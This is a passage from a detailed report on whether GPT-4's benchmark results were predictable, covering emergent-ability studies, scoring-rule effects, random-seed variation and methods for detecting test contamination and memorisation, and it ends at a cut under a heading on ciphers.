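Sometimes people care about the strict score, because a sum with even one wrong digit is wrong. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many useful tasks are like the hurdle because they require a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin everything after it.

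Finding a smooth measure after an ability has appeared is also easier than using one to forecast it. Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring-rule explanation in 2022 and checked six BIG-Bench tasks. Loss on the correct answers improved among small models whose scores were still flat, but the researchers could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Wei's later reply to critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, still lists the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as a reason emergence matters.

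A small error in forecasting accuracy per token can become a large error in forecasting accuracy on long answers. Suppose a forecaster expects 98% accuracy per token and the model reaches 99%. The forecast chance of getting every token right in a ten-token answer is 82%, and the actual chance is 90%. For a 100-token answer, the forecast is 13% and the actual chance is 37%. Barak adds that researchers often do not know how to break a task into simpler parts until a model has solved it, so they may not know which quantity to extrapolate.

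This objection does not hold where someone has correctly forecast the result. OpenAI did so for part of HumanEval, and Ruan and colleagues did so for four supposedly emergent tasks, using models' scores on other benchmarks. For tasks with no such forecast, a smooth curve drawn afterwards shows that progress was gradual, but not that anyone could have predicted the result.

### Abilities that wait for a threshold in loss

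A stricter test is whether any ability stays at chance even under a graded measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size.

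On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, scores stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2, then climbed. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model with enough training could cross the threshold too. Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models have it only when their loss is low enough.

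For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the threshold remained when they used the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. The Brier score needs careful reading. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so zero is perfect. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% scores

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

A model that is confidently wrong gets a worse Brier score than one that spreads its probabilities evenly across the answers. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the Brier score improved even before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the score for an even spread across four answers. The models were learning to spread their probabilities evenly, which requires no knowledge of the subject. A smooth improvement in the Brier score, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, therefore does not always mean progress on the task.

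Scores rise gradually after the threshold, so it is a bend in the curve. A forecaster will miss the rise if all the available scores come from models before the bend, but can extrapolate as usual from several models after it. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla scored well above chance on MMLU, so they were already past the bend, and GPT-4's MMLU score cannot be a surprise of this kind.

Nobody can use the figure of 2.2 to predict which other abilities GPT-4 should have. Loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so the losses of different developers' models are not comparable. Du and colleagues also did not test mixture-of-experts models, the design GPT-4 reportedly uses.

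### The wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the subject a year after their critique, with six other researchers. They now asked why multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict when loss is so regular. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they followed the calculation from the model's probability for the correct answer to its final score:

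1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. The model gets the point if the correct answer has the largest share.

The score becomes hard to predict at step 2, because it then also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It gets the point if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but not if it gives one wrong option 0.6 and the others nothing. A forecaster who predicts the 0.4 exactly therefore still can't tell whether the model will get the point.

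On about 90% of questions in the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the probability in step 1 had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. After step 2, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and step 3 reduced the number further. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it followed compute no more closely than the result of step 2 did. Using the Brier score therefore does not make scores predictable, even though it removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023.

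Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either option was close to beating the correct answer, so the changes don't cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which could help with such forecasts. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they did not show that the forecasts would work.

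### Models of the same size that learn different things

Experiments on emergence usually include only one model of each size, but training is partly random. A number called the random seed determines the model's starting parameters and often the order in which it sees the training text. Two models trained the same way except for the seed usually end up with almost the same loss, but one may learn a skill that the other doesn't.

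Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test examples had 40. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could do the longer sums and one of models that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share that succeeded generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably have seen the jump and missed the gradual rise in the share that succeeded.

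On a counting task with 250 random seeds per model size, the researchers could find one seed whose scores rose steadily with size and another whose scores jumped. On the addition task, scores still formed clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a graded measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so exact match had not created the clusters. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded. Good results appeared suddenly at three layers, although most models succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

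Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models from scratch many times, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the final layers with random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | MMLU scores |
|---|---|---|
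| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters | More than 20% | All near or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All near or above 25% |

The models near 0% had not learned to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, and the better models knew little more than how to guess. Most of this jump therefore reflects learning the format of the test, and the experiment does not show that models acquire knowledge at random. The scoring rule alone does not explain the split, however, because the loss on the MMLU answers also formed separate clusters. Loss on the general training text formed a single smooth cluster, which fits Ganguli and colleagues' contrast between predictable average performance and unpredictable performance on specific tasks.

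The test's format might also explain part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. They attribute the threshold to the difficulty of the questions instead, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

### What changes inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University traced some of these sudden gains to a particular part of the model. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds of each size and copies saved throughout training.

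One task was to continue a repeated sequence. If a 9 followed a run of numbers the first time, the model should predict 9 when the run appears again. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten seeds learned it at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million. Seeds of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a graded measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

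The change coincided with new attention patterns. A Transformer has many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards they concentrated on a few useful tokens, such as the one that had come next in the earlier run. (A pattern that picks out a few tokens and ignores the rest is called sparse.)

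To test whether the attention patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the model from just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the patterns from just after. This recovered most of the improvement without further training. Three other tasks gave similar results, including one in which the model must identify which person in a sentence receives something.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggested why such patterns can take so long to learn. In one task, the model had to find a few relevant cells in a sequence, which was much harder when the sequence was longer. At the greatest length, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but they learned almost at once when the researchers steered their attention towards the right cells. The main difficulty was finding those cells, and a larger model with more attention heads has more chances to find them.

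The Pythia models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not carry over to exam questions or long programs. The result still weakens the claim that sudden abilities are only an effect of the scoring rule. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in graded measures and in models' internal workings. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

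### What randomness does to a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of learning a skill rises steadily with model size, from 20% for a small model to 60% for a medium one and 95% for a large one. With one training run at each size, there is about a 30% chance that the small and medium models fail and the large one succeeds, which would look like an emergent ability. There is also about an 8% chance that only the medium model fails, which would look like a dip and a recovery.

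A forecast of a single score can be badly wrong even when the forecaster understands the situation perfectly. If the medium model scores 80% when it learns the skill and 0% when it doesn't, its expected score is

$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 0\% = 48\%$$

No medium model will score the predicted 48%. One that learns the skill will score 80%, a residual of +32 points, and one that fails to learn it will score 0%, a residual of −48. A better forecast would separately give the chance that a model learns the skill and its likely score if it does.

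Outsiders have only one GPT-4 to test, so if it has an ability that earlier models lacked, they cannot tell whether nearly every model trained the same way would have it or whether this run was lucky. The experiments suggest that luck matters less as models grow well beyond the minimum size for a skill. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for something as simple as three-digit addition, but a more plausible one for tasks that GPT-4 could only just do. A score averaged over many skills, such as an MMLU score, should also vary less between runs than success on a single skill, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

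### A procedure for testing a claimed jump

1. **Score the same answers with a strict and a graded measure.** For arithmetic, this could be exact match and token edit distance. For multiple-choice questions, record the probability of every option as well as the accuracy. Choose the graded measure before looking at the large model's result, and work out what a model that knows nothing would score on it. If the graded measure improves from the smallest models onwards and the strict one jumps, the scoring rule probably explains the jump.

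2. **Collect enough answers to detect rare successes.** To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the true rate is $p$, a tester needs about $3/p$ independent attempts. That is 300 attempts for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. On a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, a tester needs about 1,900 questions before a lead of 2 points over chance equals two standard errors.

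3. **Separate easy questions from hard ones.** *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that combining them can create an apparent threshold when progress within each group is smoother. It also recommends varying the prompt, since a real ability should not depend on one wording.

4. **Test as many scales as possible.** Plot each model as a point and leave the gaps visible, especially where neighbouring models differ tenfold in compute. Copies saved during training can fill some gaps, and plotting them against loss may reveal a threshold that a plot against size would hide.

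5. **Test several seeds where they exist, and show every result.** An average can hide two clusters. Ten seeds are enough to reveal a large split but not to rule out occasional failure: if all ten succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. For a closed model with one public version, the tester can repeat the questions but not the training, so the margin of error should allow for a different outcome from another run.

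## Checking whether the model had seen the test questions

A jump in scores that remains under a graded scoring rule can still come from memorization. If GPT-4 trained on a test's questions and answers, a high score is poor evidence that it could have worked out the answers. Only OpenAI can search GPT-4's training text, and it published the results of its search in two appendices to the technical report.

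### OpenAI's own search

OpenAI looked for each test question in the pre-training data as follows:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the question and the training text, leaving letters and digits.
2. Pick three random stretches of 50 characters from the question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Count the question as contaminated if any of the three stretches appears in a training document.
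4. Discard the contaminated questions and calculate the score again.

For exams designed for people, OpenAI reported the full score or the cleaned one, whichever was lower.

| Exam | Questions with a match | Full score | Cleaned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 39% | 163 | 169 |
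| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 | No questions left |

The search found no matches for the bar exam, so any doubt about GPT-4's percentile there must rest on something other than this search. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64.1% of the matched questions right and 83.6% of the others, whereas leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. The search checked only the question text, so a match might be just a reading passage that somebody had posted online. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the matched questions right and 60.0% of the others, but only ten questions had no match. Across all the exams, the differences were mostly small and went in both directions, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect.

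For most benchmarks, OpenAI checked a random sample of 1,000 questions.

| Benchmark | Questions with a match | Full score | Cleaned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 0.6% | 86.4% | Not given |
| GSM8K | About 1% | 92.0% | Not given |
| ARC | About 3.4% | 96.3% | Not given |
| DROP | About 21% | 82.5 (sample only) | 82.8 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |

The HumanEval figures imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the matched problems and 66% of the others. If it had memorised every matched solution, it would have solved nearly all of them.

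In its search, OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-Bench had got into the training data by mistake, and it dropped that benchmark from its results. BIG-Bench's creators had tried to prevent this by putting a canary string in every file, a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and exclude the files. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* that this works only if developers know about the precaution and comply.

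OpenAI deliberately included some of GSM8K's training problems, which are separate from its test problems, in GPT-4's pre-training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It did the same with MATH, a set of harder problems. OpenAI advises treating GPT-4's GSM8K score of 92.0% as between that of a model with no special preparation and that of a model trained specifically for the benchmark.

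### How much leaked questions can add

Suppose that a fraction $L$ of the questions leaked, that the model answers all of those correctly, and that it scores $s$ on the rest. Then

$$\text{reported score} = L + (1-L)s \qquad \text{overstatement} = L(1-s)$$

If 10% of the questions leaked, and the model gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, its reported score is 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%. If the leaked questions are as hard as the others, this overstates its ability by 4 points, the most that a leak of this size can add in that case. If the model would otherwise have got all the leaked questions wrong, the leak adds 10 points.

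If 0.6% of the MMLU questions had leaked, GPT-4's score would have risen by less than 0.1 of a point. OpenAI's search could have missed a larger leak, but McAleese's forecast for MMLU was 7.5 points too low. For leaks to account for all of that, about 36% of the questions would have had to leak, some 60 times the share that OpenAI found. Even that figure assumes that no questions leaked to the earlier models behind the forecast. Those models also trained on web text, so leaks may have raised their scores and therefore the forecast.

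### What a text search misses

Small edits can hide a question from this kind of search. A question of 100 characters contains 51 stretches of 50 characters, and changing one digit in the middle alters 50 of them. A search for three randomly chosen stretches would miss the edited copy about 94% of the time. A paraphrase or a translation is even harder to find, because it may share no long stretch of text with the original.

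OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in text could cause its check to miss a match. It also did not check the RLHF data, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular question because that dataset was much smaller than the pretraining data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites studies showing that text matching can miss paraphrased questions and that test questions can leak through other datasets derived from a benchmark.

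In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called OpenAI's method brittle. They suggested comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for similar texts. But they conceded that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

Some developers now combine several methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That makes about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but checking trillions of tokens of pre-training text as thoroughly would take far more computation. The comparison left out the reference answers, so it would not catch an answer that had leaked without its question.

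### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

Outsiders who cannot search the training text can still compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends. They only need that date and access to the model. For GPT-4, the date is September 2021, though the training data includes a small amount of later material.

Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tried it on 20 easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. GPT-4 solved all ten that dated from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the chance of ten successes all falling in the older set would be about 1 in 185,000.

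Narayanan and Kapoor compared problems published closer together in time. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021, but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, its answer included a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. Any exposure to older problems did not affect OpenAI's published Codeforces rating for GPT-4, because OpenAI had used recent contests. That rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of human competitors.

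Roberts and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They also tested it on Project Euler, a collection of maths puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They ran GPT-4's Codeforces programs on test cases, but for Project Euler they asked only for the answer. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff.

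Scores could fall on newer problems because those problems are harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore counted how often each problem appeared in code shared publicly on GitHub, and adjusted for its difficulty. Among the older problems, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count raised GPT-4's odds of passing by 4.5% on Codeforces and 47.8% on Project Euler. On newer Codeforces problems, the count made no difference, which greater difficulty would not explain.

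The evidence for contamination is good, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4 only recited solutions. GPT-4 still passed some test cases on newer Codeforces problems, and did better on the easier ones. Roberts and colleagues could not rule out that some other difference between old and new problems affected the results.

Later models show similar drops. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, on programming tasks from before and after its training cutoff. In Java, it solved 52.0% of the older tasks but only 32.8% of the newer ones, and in Scala its success rate dropped by 14.2 points to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have less code online, the rate was low both before and after the cutoff. If the newer tasks had just been harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, though low scores have less room to fall.

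This method needs questions published over a long period. MMLU came out all at once, before GPT-4's cutoff, so it has no later questions to compare.

### A new test of the same difficulty

If a benchmark's questions aren't dated, a tester can write new ones to match. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 doing this for GSM8K, as they report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the 1,205 problems in their version, GSM1k, without help from language models and matched the number of solution steps in the original.

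The main difficulty is making the new test as hard as the old one. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the quality checks. The team then removed more so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

They checked the result in three ways:

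- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two language models trained only on text from before 2021, the year OpenAI released GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

The models with the largest drops lost up to 8 points:

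| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6 |

Almost all the models in the Phi family, from Microsoft, and the Mistral family, from the French company of the same name, did worse on the new test. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did too, to a lesser extent. OpenAI's GPT models, including GPT-4, had little or no drop in score, and the same was true of Claude and Gemini.

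GPT-4's high GSM8K score therefore does not come mainly from memorised test questions. However, the comparison cannot detect very small effects. For a model that scores about 90%, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is about 1.2 points, so a drop of 1 or 2 points could be chance.

A strong model may also have seen the test questions and still be able to solve new ones. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score showed no sign of dropping on new problems. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone, and more likely that the model could solve new problems even if it had seen the old ones. Weaker models could also solve new problems, though less often. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them.

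Testing a closed model on a private benchmark requires sending the questions to its developer, which could later train on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore held back some finished problems and sent them to no one.

### Asking the model to recite

Testers can also give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. If it reproduces a long, distinctive ending word for word, it almost certainly saw the item in training. For a book, a tester can remove a character's name from a passage and ask the model to fill it in, as long as the rest of the passage does not reveal the name.

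Golchin and Surdeanu compared prompts that named the benchmark with prompts that did not. If naming it makes the model's continuation closer to the original text, the model has probably seen the benchmark. According to Roberts and colleagues, Golchin and Surdeanu concluded that GPT-4's training data contained several standard datasets.

Failure to recite a test question is much weaker evidence that the model never saw it. Roberts and colleagues gave GPT-4 the identification numbers of Codeforces problems and asked for the titles. GPT-4 was no better at naming problems that appeared more often on GitHub, although among older problems it was better at solving them. A model can therefore benefit from having seen a solution without being able to name the problem. Post-training may also teach a model not to repeat long passages, which would hide evidence that it had seen them.

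A model may be able to recite a test question but not its answer. Benchmark questions may circulate online without their solutions, as GPT-4's LSAT results suggest. Testers should therefore ask for the answer separately and check whether the model does better on the questions it can recite.

### Token probabilities and question order

A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it trained on. For each open model they tested, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable the GSM8K test questions were:

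$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. Dividing by $c$ makes models that split text into tokens differently comparable.

Models that assigned the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training with a reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution, leaked information about correct reasoning to it without exposing it to the questions. The Llemma models, by contrast, gave the questions a high probability and had almost no drop, though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the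 training data.

Leaks are therefore only part of the reason for the drops. Developers might also collect training problems that resemble the benchmark, or save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the best benchmark score.

A different test uses the order of the questions. The order in a benchmark's file is usually arbitrary, so a model that never saw the file should not give that order a higher probability than any other. A tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 99 random orders. Without contamination, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. The test misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model saw them on separate web pages.

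Outsiders can rarely use either test on a model like GPT-4, because both need the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only the model's answer, or at most the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote. Post-training can also hide traces of pre-training by changing the model's probabilities.

### Practice on the type of task

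GPT-4 could have benefited from GSM8K's training questions without seeing its test questions. Training on school maths problems can make a model better at similar ones, including those in GSM1k. A new test matched to GSM8K, such as GSM1k, can therefore rule out memorised test questions as the reason for a high score, but it cannot measure how much training on similar problems helped.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured that effect by giving every model the same practice. They took 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later. Around that date, developers began to report adding question-and-answer material to pre-training, or choosing their data by how well it improved benchmark scores.

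They then fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is the score, $C$ is the training compute and $r$ is the score from guessing. Scores stay flat until compute reaches $c_e$, then rise in a straight line with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

To even out how much practice the models had, the researchers fine-tuned them all on the same data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K.

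| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before equal practice | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' lead after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The remaining half-point leads were not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already received plenty of it.

The researchers also deliberately reproduced the lead by fine-tuning some of the older models and leaving identical copies unchanged. This opened a gap of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After they gave both groups the same further training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

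Another experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models led because they had memorised the questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored the probability of each answer's full text. A large advantage appeared when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, so the newer models were probably better at the format.

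As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models more practice, the sudden rise in scores that looks like emergence gradually disappeared, and much smaller models began to beat chance on MMLU. This strengthens the case that the multiple-choice format explains part of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found. The smaller models may have known some of the answers but been unable to use the format.

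Nobody outside OpenAI can run this adjustment on the original GPT-4, but the size of the effect matters for judging its scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 34.9 points on GSM8K, and practice alone added 22.3 points for older open models. On MMLU, the effect was 8.6 points, which is larger than McAleese's forecasting error, so a model could beat a forecast by that much because its developer had prepared it for multiple-choice tests. Both effects are averages from much smaller models, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much practice GPT-4 had compared with its predecessors, so they cannot be subtracted from GPT-4's scores.

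Whether practice on similar problems counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. It may not matter to someone who wants a model to solve school maths problems. But anyone testing whether a model does better than its compute would predict has to allow for it, because practice alone can create a 20-point gap on GSM8K between two models with the same compute.

### Checks on newer models

Contamination has since led developers to abandon some benchmarks. OpenAI no longer evaluates its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that it helped create. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview notes that OpenAI found signs of memorisation on that benchmark. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with many images from exams and textbooks, because a large fraction of the images were in its training data and it could not easily write equivalent new questions.

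Anthropic still reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, along with a harder version, SWE-bench Pro, and a version in several programming languages. It found signs of memorisation in all three, so replacing the benchmark had not solved the problem. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced functions from the official solution exactly.

To estimate the effect, Anthropic had another Claude model compare each solution with the official one and give a probability that it was memorised. Anthropic then removed every problem with a probability above 0.7 for any of the models, which was 8% to 15% of each benchmark. This reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on the multilingual version, so memorisation can explain only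 part of them, unless the check missed many memorised solutions.

Anthropic searched the training data for questions from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, and found most of them together with their answers. It then rewrote 100 questions so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

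If the models had relied on memorised answers, their scores should have fallen on the rewritten questions. The test could have missed a small effect of memorisation, because the rewritten questions might have been slightly easier and, with only 100 items, the standard error of a score near 86% is about 3.5 points. But Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on the benchmark without tools, 24.6 points more than Opus 4.6, and a small effect could not account for that lead.

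Leaks matter more when two models have similar scores. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. When Anthropic removed the search tools and gave Mythos Preview no time to reason, it got 24.0% right. Some of those answers came from long chains of deduction, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the figure for short responses, a better upper limit on memorisation. By the formula above, a leak of that size would inflate the score by about 2.3 points, which is most of the 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have memorised some answers too, in which case leaks would explain less of the lead.

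Mythos Preview could not have seen the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems in training, because the contest took place after its training data ended. It scored 97.6%, while Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's own, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault with 58 of the 60 solutions. However, the contest has only six problems, and a score on a new exam doesn't show how much a model practised on old ones.

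## Testing with altered and newly made tasks

A model can do well on a new exam because it was trained on thousands of similar questions. To find out whether its skill goes further than that, testers alter the task, aiming for a version that is about as hard but much rarer in training text. A general ability should carry over to the new version, so a sharp fall in the score suggests that the model relied partly on familiarity with the original.

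The result matters for the claim about GPT-4 because its training should roughly produce a high score on a familiar task, while a high score on a task that the training text hardly covers would be more surprising. The method's weak point is that it assumes the original and altered versions are equally difficult, so it helps to check for each test whether people would also find the altered version harder.

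### The invented tasks in "Sparks"

For *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had early access to GPT-4 but not to the details of its training data. They had to assume that it might have seen any existing benchmark, so they made up their own tasks. These included writing code that draws a unicorn and editing melodies written out as text.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 often came close to human level on such tasks and could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence.

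The researchers chose which examples to show, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 would succeed on a random sample of similar tasks. They also looked for failures, and reported that GPT-4 planned badly in arithmetic and in writing. The version they tested was still in development, so outsiders could not repeat the work on the same model.

The tests also lacked a baseline, because the researchers compared GPT-4 with older models such as ChatGPT and not with a forecast of its performance. GPT-4 drew a good unicorn, but the researchers did not give it a more familiar or less familiar version of the same task for comparison.

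### Familiar tasks under unusual rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made that kind of comparison on 11 tasks, including drawing and music. They gave GPT-4 each task in its normal form and in a "counterfactual" form, which changes a rule but keeps the general procedure.

One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 had understood each new rule. For base 9, they asked it for the number after a given one, which requires carrying at the right point.

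These are GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Normal | Changed | Understood the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a Python program's result | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
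| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |

GPT-4 did worse on every altered task in the table. It may have been guessing on the chess task, where guessing would score 50%, but it kept some of its skill on most of the others. Its scores also depended on how common the new rule was. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to base 10.

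Wu and colleagues admit that they could not make every pair of tasks equally hard. Base 11 has an extra digit, and finding a note in another key may take two steps instead of one. They did not test people, but they hypothesize that people might do worse under time pressure and could adapt given enough time. Most adults would surely make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, so a drop in GPT-4's score does not by itself show that it learned arithmetic in an inhuman way.

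The size of the drop also depended on how much help GPT-4 had. After 16 worked examples, it scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, reducing the gap from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues still consider the remaining gap substantial and doubt that a better prompt would close it. But GPT-4 was much more capable of base-9 addition than its earlier score of 38.6% suggested.

They also answer the objection that the result is trivial because any model will do best on what it has seen most. They argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base. That is a fair standard for judging reasoning, but the supposedly trivial explanation is the important one for judging whether GPT-4 exceeds its training, because its scores were highest where its training had probably given it the most practice.

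### Common and rare ciphers

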